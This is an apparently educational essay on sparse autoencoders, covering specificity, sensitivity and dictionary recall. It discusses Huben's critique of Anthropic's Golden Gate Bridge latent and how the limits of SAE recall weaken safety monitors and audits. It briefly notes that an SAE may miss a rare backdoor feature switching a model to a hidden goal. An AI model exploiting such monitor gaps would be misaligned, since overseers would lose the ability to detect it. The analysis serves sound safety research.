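# Specificity and recall in sparse autoencoder features

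## Sparse autoencoders and the origin of the two questions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can name. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. An SAE consists mostly of thousands or millions of units, and researchers hope that each unit responds to a single concept, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge, or a bug in code. Many papers call these units "features", but "latent" is the safer word because the same papers also use "feature" for whatever the language model itself represents. The full set of latents in an SAE is its dictionary, and their number is the dictionary's width.

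We can ask two questions about a dictionary. When a latent fires, is its concept present? And does the dictionary contain the concepts one would want to find? The papers that made SAEs popular focused mostly on what happens when a latent fires. In 2024 a reader of one of them pointed out how much this left unanswered.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A piece can be smaller than a letter. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention an Arabic letter that reaches their model as two tokens. For each token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, studied a language model with a single layer, and the activation vector they examined had 512 entries, one for each neuron.

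The texts on which a single neuron's number is high often have nothing in common, which makes it hard to interpret such a list entry by entry. One neuron in that small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text, so anyone who sees it fire learns very little. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record a colour. If it uses one for red and the other for blue, it cannot record green. It can instead use three directions spread evenly around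 the plane, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). It can then record all three colours, but some mixtures land on the same point. For example, a dark red (one third of full red) and a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue) both land at (1/3, 0), because the green and blue in the pink together cancel two thirds of its red. If at most two of the three colours ever occur together, each point stands for exactly one mixture, though this rules out white, which needs all three. The first of the two numbers changes with red, green and blue alike, as a polysemantic neuron's activation changes with several features.

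So superposition depends on sparsity, where only a few features are active at any moment. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed this in tiny networks that had to compress five artificial features into two dimensions. When all five features were always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

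The number of almost perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that with d dimensions, n features and well-spread directions, one simple layer can detect which features are active in nearly every case, as long as the number active stays within the order of d/log n. For this to work with every combination of active features, the limit drops to the order of √d. These theorems assume that the directions are known. In a real language model, nobody knows the directions or is certain that the model represents features this way. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what carries over from their toy models to real networks.

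### How an SAE works

An SAE has to learn the directions from examples. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and, for each latent i, forms a weighted sum of the vector's entries, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative (the operation called ReLU):

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The result is the strength with which latent i fires. The decoder gives every latent a direction dᵢ in the space of activation vectors and tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength, plus a fixed offset c:

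$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a very large number of tokens:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The squared distance between x and its reconstruction measures what the SAE failed to reconstruct. The sum is a penalty on active latents, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses, and it pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this version in *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's mid-sized model. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise reduce it by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. If every direction has length one, that factor drops out and leaves the simpler form in *Latent Terms* (2026), a paper on document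 retrieval: squared error plus λ times the sum of the strengths.

The colour example can show what the loss rewards. Take three latents whose directions are exactly the red, green and blue ones above, no offset, and λ = 0.1. Yellow light is full red plus full green, which puts it at about (0.5, 0.87). Here are four ways in which the latents might fire on it:

| Strength of red, green, blue | Squared error | Charge for firing | Loss |
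|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Red alone rebuilds yellow badly. Two of the other rows rebuild it perfectly, and the penalty for firing is lower for the one with fewer and weaker latents, which is also the true recipe. The last row does even better because its latents fire slightly too weakly, which reduces the penalty. Templeton and colleagues list this effect, called shrinkage, among the method's known defects.

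The table omits a solution with an even lower loss. An SAE that could learn its own directions might point one latent at yellow and activate it at strength 1, for a loss of only 0.10. If yellow came up often enough, training would push towards a yellow latent, whether or not the network that produced these points used yellow as a feature. A low loss therefore does not prove that the latents match the features the model uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish the objective, which rewards reconstruction and sparsity, from the recovery of any particular structure.

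The loss also has no term for importance, whether to people in general or to safety in particular. Renaming red "comma" and green "nerve agent" would not change any number in the table. Elhage and colleagues did include importance in the loss of their toy networks, by multiplying each feature's squared error by a weight they chose. They could do that because they had made up the features and had a list of them. Someone training an SAE has no such list, and the error is an unweighted sum over the entries of the activation vector. A concept tends to get its own latent if, over all the training text, that latent reduces reconstruction error by more than its firing adds to the loss.

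Later designs mostly change how the SAE enforces sparsity. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active per token, BatchTopK fixes the total across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a latent stays at zero. None of these rules contains a term for importance either. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, still uses the plain two-part loss.

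### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In the autumn of 2023, two groups showed that SAEs could extract readable latents from language models. Cunningham and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer model.

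Bricken and colleagues wanted to establish several things about a latent, including its specificity and sensitivity. Specificity means that when the latent fires, the concept is usually present, so P(concept present | latent fires) is high, where the bar means "given that". Statisticians call this probability precision. (In medicine, "specificity" means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.) Sensitivity means that when the concept is present, the latent usually fires, so P(latent fires | concept present) is high. They took more care to establish specificity, explaining that a single neuron responds to unrelated things, whereas a latent that fires in only one narrow context does not. Specificity was therefore the right property to test first to show that latents are better than neurons.

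Whether the method would scale from a one-layer model to a commercial product was still an open question. Templeton and colleagues, from the same team, published their answer on 21 May 2024 (a preprint version followed in May 2026). They took activation vectors from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet and trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576 (1M), 4,194,304 (4M) and 33,554,432 (34M) latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, which for the 34M dictionary is less than one in 100,000. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activation vectors, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

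Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. By that count, roughly 2% of the latents were dead in the 1M dictionary, 35% in the 4M and 65% in the 34M. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million alive latents, only about 11 times as many as the smallest, although it was 32 times as wide.

For a few latents with straightforward meanings, the team tried to show that each latent was specific and that it influenced the model's behaviour. They had another Claude model score specificity against a rubric. Influence on behaviour meant that forcing a latent to fire should change the model's output to match. In the best-known case, the researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal strength, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They did only a basic check of sensitivity, which had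 been on the 2023 list, and noted that it was hard to measure properly.

### The reply

Among the first detailed responses was *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Robert Huben posted on the forum LessWrong under the username Robert_AIZI. He also published it in his newsletter, *From AI to ZI*, on 3 June 2024. Huben had trained SAEs himself, and Templeton and colleagues cite his earlier report that SAEs missed most of the features he was looking for in a model that plays the board game Othello.

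Huben liked a good deal of the Claude study. His main worry was about what he named "called-shot" features, the ones a researcher decides to look for before knowing what the SAE will turn up. Even if Claude contained a single feature that would solve AI alignment outright, he wrote, the luck of the training run might decide whether an SAE found it. To back this up he tallied how many safety-related latents from the smallest dictionary had counterparts in the largest. And he set Anthropic's measure beside the one he cared about:

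- p(feature is relevant | feature activates)
- p(feature is found by the SAE | feature is important)

The word "feature" means different things in these two lines. The feature that "activates" is a latent, a unit that exists in the SAE by construction, while the feature that the SAE may or may not have "found" is a model feature, something inside Claude that perhaps no latent captures. Specificity is a share of the tokens on which a given latent fires. Huben's quantity, which could be called dictionary recall, is a share of model features. It also differs from sensitivity, which is measured by counting texts and presupposes a latent to test. In the colour example, suppose the SAE had no blue latent. Its red and green latents could still have perfect specificity, firing only when red and green were present, and checking them would not reveal that blue was missing.

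Huben also wrote, incorrectly, that finding all features, or a chosen set of them, "is something Anthropic does not address". In a section on completeness, Templeton and colleagues check how far the dictionaries cover families of concepts such as chemical elements and London boroughs. They also say that they are far from finding all the features in the layer they studied, and are quite likely "orders of magnitude short".

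They had no estimate of how many features Sonnet has in total. Some of Huben's readers offered estimates in the comments. One guessed that Sonnet was about the size of Llama-70B, an open model whose activation vectors have some 8,200 entries, and that the number of things a model can know grows with the square of that figure, which gives about 67 million features. Another supposed that a model of that size memorises around 6 billion bits, which at 12 bits per feature gives 500 million features, but doubted that SAEs would work at all on features so sparse. Even on the generous assumption that each of the 12 million alive latents in the largest dictionary matches a different model feature, the dictionary holds at most about 18% of the features on the lower guess and about 2.4% on the higher. Both percentages rest on a model size that Anthropic has never disclosed, so they are order-of-magnitude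 estimates at best. They also cover all features, and the share of important features in the dictionary could be higher or much lower.

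## Which probability a safety claim depends on

The two probabilities that Huben set side by side differ in two respects: one is a precision and the other a recall, and one counts texts while the other counts model features. Separating the two distinctions gives four quantities:

| | Counted over texts, for one latent | Counted over features, for a whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Specificity: of the texts on which the latent fires, the share that contain the concept | Dictionary precision: of the latents in the dictionary, the share that match a real model feature |
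| Recall | Sensitivity: of the texts that contain the concept, the share on which the latent fires | Dictionary recall: of the important model features, the share that some latent captures |

Suppose researchers have labelled a latent "nerve agents" and run it over 1,000,000 short passages of text, of which 1,000 are about nerve agents. The latent fires on 400 passages, and 380 of those are about nerve agents. Its specificity is 380/400, or 95%, and its sensitivity is 380/1,000, or 38%.

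The latent's specificity in the medical sense, its true negative rate, is 99.998%, because it does not fire on 998,980 of the 999,000 snippets unrelated to nerve agents. This number is nearly useless for a rare concept, since a latent that fired on 400 snippets and was wrong every time would still score 99.96%, and one that never fired would score 100%.

Suppose that a safety team considers 50 concepts important, including nerve agents, and that the model represents all 50 but only 20 have a latent. Dictionary recall is then 20/50, or 40%. Tests of the nerve-agent latent would not reveal the 30 missing concepts, just as tests of the red and green latents would not reveal a missing blue one. The count also depends on how strictly researchers define "captures". If a latent must fire on at least half of the relevant texts, the nerve-agent latent fails and the count drops to 19. A figure for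 dictionary recall therefore means little without the required sensitivity.

To estimate dictionary precision, the team could draw 200 latents at random and check how many match something the model itself represents. If 140 do, dictionary precision is about 70%. A latent can pass every test on texts and still fail this check. The yellow latent in the colour example would fire on all yellow light and on nothing else, though the network might have no yellow feature. Dictionary precision also affects estimates of coverage. The figure of 18% for the largest Claude dictionary assumed that every alive latent matched a different model feature. If only 70% did, coverage would be about 12.5%.

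These quantities are easy to confuse. Near the end of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Huben proposes a "quick-and-easy test of specificity" for the Golden Gate Bridge latent. He suggests searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting how strongly the latent fires on it. This measures sensitivity, and only for one way of mentioning the bridge, because it starts from texts that mention the bridge and checks whether the latent fires. A test of specificity has to start from the firings and check whether the text mentions the bridge. The experiment is useful but mislabeled, and a good result would not have answered Huben's own complaint that the latent often fires on text unrelated to the bridge.

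### Alarms, monitors and audits

If a company runs the nerve-agent latent over conversations with its model and alerts an employee whenever the latent fires, the claim that an alert is real depends on specificity. When deciding how to respond to an alert, the employee can ignore the conversations that the latent missed and the 30 concepts without latents.

However, the 95% measured on the test snippets may not hold for the company's conversations, because specificity depends on how common the concept is. If only 100 snippets in a million were about nerve agents, and the latent kept the same sensitivity and false positive rate, it would fire correctly on 38 snippets and wrongly on about 20, for a specificity of about 65%. At 10 in a million, specificity would be about 16%, so most alarms would be false.

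The company could raise the threshold so that only strong firings count. Huben argues that shutting an AI down whenever a latent for code errors fires too much would cause too many false alarms, but that a higher threshold would miss some real errors. For nerve agents, a higher threshold might leave 150 firings, of which 149 are correct. Specificity would rise to 99.3% and sensitivity would fall to 14.9%.

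A latent can also fire correctly and still be weaker evidence than it seems. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A latent might have perfect specificity for the concept "this text involves deception" and fire on a novel about a con man. Someone who wants to know whether the model is deceiving its user needs the latent's specificity for that behavior, which could be far lower.

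"This monitor catches most cases" is a claim about recall. For nerve agents alone, the relevant number is sensitivity, and a monitor built on this one latent would miss 620 of 1,000 cases. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, often failing to fire on texts similar to the ones that activate them.

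But a monitor can use more than one latent. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, Turner, Jermyn and Batson report that latents the company had showcased did not fire on most of the snippets where their concept was present, but other latents often did. They conclude that one latent's sensitivity does not show how well the whole SAE captures a concept. If three latents each caught 38% of the nerve-agent snippets independently, together they would catch 76%. They would catch fewer if they tended to fire on the same snippets. Combining them could also produce as many as 60 false alarms.

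If the monitor has to cover all 50 concepts, dictionary recall matters as well. Suppose the concepts are equally common, and the latents for the 20 concepts that have one each have a sensitivity of 38%. The monitor then catches 0.4 × 0.38, or about 15%, of all cases. Perfect latents would raise this only to 40%, so tuning the thresholds could not make the claim true with this dictionary.

The claim that "an audit will turn up at least one clue" requires much less recall. Suppose that a model has a hidden problem involving five features, any of which would give an auditor a clue, and that each has a 40% chance of having a latent. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one feature has a latent is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. This result depends heavily on independence. If all five features are very rare, for example, the SAE may miss them for the same reason, and the probability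 could be as low as 40%.

The auditor might not need a latent dedicated to the problem. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. An audit also doesn't have to catch every problem if it is only one of several safeguards. An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog calls this strategy "putting up bumpers" and proposes many largely independent defences, including interpretability audits, tests that try to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring soon after release. If the other defences missed 10% of problems, adding an independent audit that caught 40% of problems would reduce the share missed to 6%.

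### The hope of checking every feature

The most ambitious safety claim is that a model represents nothing dangerous. A single dangerous feature would refute it, so anyone making the claim needs to have found all, or nearly all, of the model's features. The hope of doing this goes back to Anthropic's work on superposition.

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. They thought a list of all its features was a promising tool, because it would allow statements about every feature and perhaps rule out dangers nobody had thought of. Superposition was the obstacle, because without it a list of the neurons would already be a list of the features. They therefore called any method that can list all the features a "solution to superposition".

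In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) noted that machine learning researchers usually measure average performance over a set of examples, whereas a claim like "a model will never lie" is about the worst case, including on inputs unlike anything in the tests. Olah suggested that enumerating a complete set of features might cover all of the model's behaviour "in some sense", but called the idea vague and highly speculative.

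The approach became known as enumerative safety. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), a workshop report, traces it to the superposition paper and describes it as calling a model safe if all of its features are safe, or unsafe if one or more are harmful or "simply have unknown behavior". That last condition makes the task harder because someone has to understand every feature as well as find it. If a dictionary had a latent for 95% of the features and people understood 95% of those latents, they could judge the safety of about 90% of the features.

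*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an August 2023 LessWrong post, criticises enumerative safety, which it defines, following the researcher Neel Nanda, as listing all the features and inspecting them for dangerous capabilities or intentions. The post argues that this is "doomed from the start" because no feature is dangerous in itself. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises dangerous guns. A model's awareness of its own situation may likewise draw on features for the date, its location and its users' needs, and removing those would make the model perform worse.

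This objection to sorting features into safe and dangerous ones seems right, but Elhage and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They expected any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too, and suggested a subtler claim, that features for deception take no part in certain computations. In its discussion of Olah's essay, the post argues that this is still enumerative safety, stated in terms of circuits (groups of features working together) instead of single features. A claim about circuits also needs higher recall. If each feature independently has a 60% chance of having a latent, all three features in a three-feature circuit have latents only 22% of the time.

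The other objection is that there may be no complete list of features to aim for. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asks whether "dog" is one concept or a compound of all the breeds. He also imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A wide SAE might learn nine latents, one for each combination, but the longer list would not mean a better understanding. Smith worries more about knowledge that has no feature of its own. A chess program may follow the rule for how knights move without storing it anywhere, because the rule is implicit in many small computations. If dangerous abilities can be like that, a dictionary with perfect recall would still not show them.

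Both criticisms date from before 2025, and views have since shifted toward them. In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that the field had largely moved away from treating latents as a model's true variables, and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He added that people still value SAEs for exploring and debugging models. Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many.

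### What silence proves

A weaker version of the claim is still useful. If a team tests a model for one particular danger and no latent fires, how reassured should they be?

Suppose that before the test there is a 10% chance that the model has the dangerous feature. If it does, the dictionary has a latent for it with probability r = 0.6. If that latent exists, it fires on a text that should trigger it with probability s = 0.5. For simplicity, there are no false alarms, so nothing fires if the model does not have the feature.

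The team tries one text that should trigger the feature. If the feature exists, the latent fires with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and stays silent with probability 0.7. The probability that the feature exists and nothing fires is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the probability that it doesn't exist and nothing fires is 0.9. Given that nothing fired, the chance that the feature exists is 0.07/0.97, or 7.2%.

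More texts help, but only up to a point. If the latent exists and its chance of firing is independent from text to text, it stays silent on all of n texts with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, which soon becomes tiny. If the latent does not exist, every text will be silent, however many the team tries. So with the feature present, the probability of complete silence is

$$L_n = (1 - r) + r(1 - s)^n$$

and the chance that the feature exists after n silent texts is

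$$P(\text{feature exists} \mid n \text{ silent texts}) = \frac{0.1\,L_n}{0.1\,L_n + 0.9}$$

As n grows, Lₙ approaches 1 − r and never falls below it. The table gives the result for two values of dictionary recall, with a sensitivity of 0.5 in both cases:

| Silent texts | Dictionary recall 0.6 | Dictionary recall 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 0.88% |
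| 10 | 4.3% | 0.56% |
| Unlimited | 4.3% | 0.55% |

With a dictionary recall of 0.6, the first five texts provide almost all the reassurance the team can get. A more sensitive latent would lower the probability to 4.3% sooner, but no further. Lowering it from 10% to 0.1% would require a dictionary recall of about 99.1%.

The assumption that the texts are independent favours the safety claim. A latent might have a sensitivity of 0.5 because it always fires on English and never on other languages. If all the test texts are in French, silences after the first add no evidence, and the chance stays at 7.2%. The team also has to know what kind of text should trigger the feature, which is hard for a danger that nobody has thought of. Enumerative safety would avoid these problems by having people read descriptions of all the latents instead of testing them on texts. But even if the readers would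 always recognise the dangerous latent and they find nothing, the chance only falls to 4.3%, the same limit as before, because the dangerous feature may not have a latent.

A wider dictionary may raise one recall and lower the other. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as width grows in all seven SAE variants they tested. Suppose that widening the dictionary raises r from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers s from 0.5 to 0.3. After one silent text, the probability that the danger is present is 7.8% with the wider dictionary and 7.2% with the narrower one. After four, it is 4.2% with the wider dictionary and 4.6% with the narrower one. More silent texts can't lower the wider dictionary's figure below 2.2%. A team that can test only one or two texts per danger might therefore do better with the narrower dictionary.

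A latent that fires can be strong evidence even when recall is poor. If we assume false alarms on 1% of texts instead of none, a single firing raises the chance that the feature is present from 10% to about 77%. Dictionaries with low recall are therefore much better at showing that a feature is present than at ruling it out.

### What counts as important

Dictionary recall depends on which features count as important. A feature could count as important because it affects the model's outputs, interests people, or is relevant to harm.

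Templeton and colleagues measured a latent's effect on outputs either by estimating from the model's gradients how much its prediction would change without the latent (attribution), or by setting the latent to zero and running the model again (ablation). In one prompt, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels". The latents that did most to favour "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The sadness latent was not among the three that fired most strongly on the prompt, excluding those that fire on the token that starts every text. One of those three responded to "be" in "want to be", and another to the word "alone". A latent that fires strongly therefore does not always matter for the answer.

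Ablation works only on latents that exist. The missing features are in the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Researchers can measure the effect of that part as a whole but cannot divide it among features they have not identified. Averaging effects over text also gives more weight to common features. Olah suggests in *Circuits Updates* that the vast majority of a model's features may be extremely rare, and adds in passing that these are "less important, since they're uncommon". This is true of a feature's total effect over ordinary text. Suppose one feature fires on one token in a hundred, and another fires on one in a billion but changes the output 1,000 times as much when it does. The common feature still has 10,000 times the total effect. But the rare feature could recognise a secret password and switch the model to a hidden goal.

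If "important" means interesting to people, the denominator is a list people draw up, such as the chemical elements or the safety team's 50 concepts. Such a list is easy to count, but it may include things the model does not represent, and missing those is not a fault in an SAE. Templeton and colleagues therefore confirmed that Claude could name all the London boroughs before drawing conclusions from how many had latents. Such a list also leaves out features that people have no word for, such as Smith's example of a variable that counts the rounds of a repeated calculation. That variable has a clear role inside the model but corresponds to nothing in its input or output text.

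Most safety claims depend on recall for features relevant to harm, which are the hardest to count. Templeton and colleagues call a feature safety-relevant if it is plausibly connected to ways in which AI systems may cause harm. Nobody has a complete list of such features, and it is unclear what the list should include. If it includes everyday features that a harmful plan would use, such as those for dates and places, it will contain many common concepts that probably have latents, and recall will look high. A list restricted to specialised knowledge, such as how to make a nerve agent, would consist mostly of rare concepts, and recall could be much lower.

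The same dictionary's recall can therefore vary widely depending on which concepts are counted. Of the safety team's 50 concepts, 20 had latents. Suppose these 20 include nine of the ten concepts with the largest effect on outputs, but only one of the ten most relevant to harm. Dictionary recall is then 90% for effect on outputs, 40% for the whole list and 10% for harm. If the team used the 90% recall in the calculation on silence, unlimited testing would seem to lower the chance of a dangerous feature from 10% to 1.1%. With the 10% recall that applies to harmful features, testing would lower that chance only to 9.1%.

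## Measuring specificity

Specificity is the easiest of the four quantities to measure, because researchers only need to check texts on which the latent fires. They run the model over a large body of text and sample such passages. A person or a language model reads some of them and writes a short description of what they have in common. A judge, which can be a person, a simple program or another language model, then grades how well further passages fit the description. Finally, the researchers plot the grades against how strongly the latent fired.

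### Concepts that a program can recognise

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tested several latents with concepts so simple that a short program could act as the judge. One latent in their one-layer model seemed to respond to Arabic script. For each token, the program took a short string s ending in that token and computed

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

The fraction compares how likely the string is in Arabic script with how likely it is in the training text as a whole. By Bayes' rule, it equals P(Arabic script | s) divided by P(Arabic script). This form is easy to estimate because Arabic characters have their own Unicode blocks. If all the characters in the string are Arabic, P(Arabic script | s) is 1. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so the fraction is then 1/0.0013, or about 770. If the string contains any other character, the program sets P(Arabic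 script | s) to one in ten billion, and the score becomes strongly negative.

Of the tokens on which the latent fired, 81% were in Arabic script, more than 600 times the share in the text as a whole. This proportion rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5. Later studies of other latents also found that strong activations matched the concept closely and weak ones were more mixed.

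A program can also mislabel text and make a latent look less specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues tested a DNA latent with a program that looked for strings of the letters A, T, C and G, but the program could miss a sequence because of a single space, as in "TGG AGT". When they checked random examples on which the latent and the program disagreed, the latent had correctly indicated DNA in all but two.

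### A language model as the judge

A discussion of neuroscience has no alphabet of its own, so this method does not work for most of the concepts in a large model. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, as the judge. Opus compared the description of a latent with a passage in which the researchers had highlighted where the latent fired, and gave one of four grades:

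- 0: the description is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: it is only vaguely related to the passage, or related to a part far from the highlighted text.
- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text nearby.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

Opus graded about 1,000 firings for each of four latents, and the researchers checked some of the grades by hand. The latents for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain sciences came from the 34M dictionary, and those for popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure came from the 1M dictionary. For all four, Opus judged that the strongest firings closely matched the latent's description, and the grades fell as the firings became weaker.

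Many weak firings were still somewhat related to the description. The bridge latent fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges elsewhere. The transit latent fired strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

Templeton and colleagues presented these results as graphs of the four grades. Calculating specificity from such a graph requires deciding which grades count as "concept present". A passage about another suspension bridge might get a 2, and whether that counts as a success depends on what the latent will be used for.

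The team had picked the four latents because their meanings were straightforward, so the results are weak evidence about a typical latent. To study typical latents, they compared 100 randomly chosen latents with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Opus wrote a description of each from some of its activating texts, then used the description to predict its activations on other texts. On average, the predictions were significantly better for the latents. Random latents also scored significantly higher than neurons from the preceding layer on the 0 to 3 rubric.

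This is good evidence that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, but neurons are an easy baseline to beat. In the 2023 study, one of the researchers scored latents and neurons from the one-layer model on a 14-point scale without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the researcher could not even guess what the neuron represented.

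For a harder comparison, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their language model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. When Claude wrote and tested the descriptions, the median latent from the shuffled model scored higher than that of the real one. Many of the shuffled model's latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", wherever it appeared, which makes them very easy to describe. The human annotator preferred the real model's latents, partly because the human scale also included each latent's effect on the output. A high automated score can therefore reflect patterns in the text that the model has not learned to use. SAEs that are themselves partly random also score almost as well as fully trained ones.

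### Which firings to sample

Most latents fire weakly far more often than strongly, so the choice of sample can change the measured specificity a great deal. Imagine a latent that fires 1,000 times, with strengths between 0 and 8:

| Strength | Firings | Share with the concept present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 800 | 25% |
| 2 to 4 | 120 | 75% |
| 4 to 6 | 50 | 96% |
| 6 to 8 | 30 | 100% |

A researcher who looks only at the 20 strongest firings will report a specificity of 100%. One who takes the same number of firings from each strength band will report 74%. Weighting each firing by its strength, taken as the middle of its band, gives 57%. Counting every firing equally gives 37%, the only one of the four figures that matches the definition of specificity.

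Bricken and colleagues divided the range of activation strengths into 11 equal bands because many neurons that respond to unrelated things seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their top examples. Sampling equally from each band shows how the meaning changes with strength. Weighting the samples by strength measures how much of a latent's total activity comes from the concept. Most of the Arabic latent's activity came from Arabic script.

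The sample also affects the description. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared descriptions of more than 500 latents. Descriptions written from only the strongest firings were concise and good at ruling out texts on which the latent did not fire, but they missed many weaker firings. Descriptions written from the whole range covered more of the weaker firings, though some were too broad to be informative. A study that uses only the strongest firings both to write and to test its descriptions would not detect that they miss weaker ones.

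Small samples also add random error. If a latent's true specificity is 80%, an estimate from 20 randomly chosen firings is typically off by about nine percentage points. With 1,000 firings, as in the Claude study, the typical error is a little over one point.

### The Golden Gate Bridge dispute

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Huben objected that most firings of the Golden Gate Bridge latent have nothing to do with the bridge. He compared naming a latent after its strongest firings to calling water "the drowning liquid". He wrote that, by Anthropic's own rubric, the text on a median firing is "irrelevant" to the bridge, and that the name fits only at very high strengths, which he roughly estimated from Anthropic's graph to account for under 10% of firings.

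Huben also noted that Anthropic's public browser of latents showed examples from evenly spaced bands of activation strength, but not the share of firings in each band. For the imaginary latent above, the top two bands would fill half the page but contain only 8% of the firings. He suggested printing the share beside each band, which would be easy and would let readers judge for themselves.

Templeton and colleagues had already discussed weak firings. They thought the strongest firings affected the model's behaviour most, so specificity mattered most there. Bricken and colleagues had given a good reason for this in the one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to how strongly it fires. The arguments for larger models were only heuristic. In two prompts that Templeton and colleagues analysed, the correlation between how strongly a latent fired and how much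 the output changed without it was only 0.12. This doesn't refute the argument, because the correlation compares different latents, whereas the argument is about weak and strong firings of the same latent.

Their other reply was that rounding weak firings to zero improves specificity without adding much to the reconstruction error. For the imaginary latent, removing every firing below 2 raises specificity from 37% to 84%. The error added by removing a firing grows roughly with the square of its strength, and the 800 weak firings contribute only about 17% of the sum of squared strengths. However, 200 of the 368 correct firings disappear too, so the latent would miss more cases.

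One of Huben's co-authors replied in the comments that a percentage weighted by strength would be a fairer measure. The co-author agreed that weak firings matter somewhat, since removing them makes the model's predictions a little worse. For example, the model might use a code-error latent's weak firings for some other computation, or several latents firing weakly together might represent deception, and someone who hid all weak firings would not see either.

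Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, later tested whether weak firings have any pattern. They used an odd-one-out test instead of written descriptions. The judge sees five short passages and has to pick the intruder, the one on which the latent does not fire. The latent fires at a similar strength on the other four. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 latents from a small language model, the two researchers, acting as judges, were right 65% of the time, and 78% when the firings were among the strongest. Accuracy was lower for weak firings but still well above chance, so weak firings have some pattern.

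A latent's weak firings may have a different meaning from its strong ones. In one test, the language model Llama 3.1 70B had to pick out the odd passage from a set of five, where the latent fired strongly on four and weakly on one. It chose the weak one 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if weak and strong firings looked the same.

Huben was therefore right that a name taken from the strongest activations may not fit the rest, although "irrelevant" is probably too strong a word for many of the weak ones. A more accurate label would include a threshold, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge, when the latent is above half its maximum strength". Anyone who quotes a specificity for the latent should use the same threshold.

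### How common the concept is

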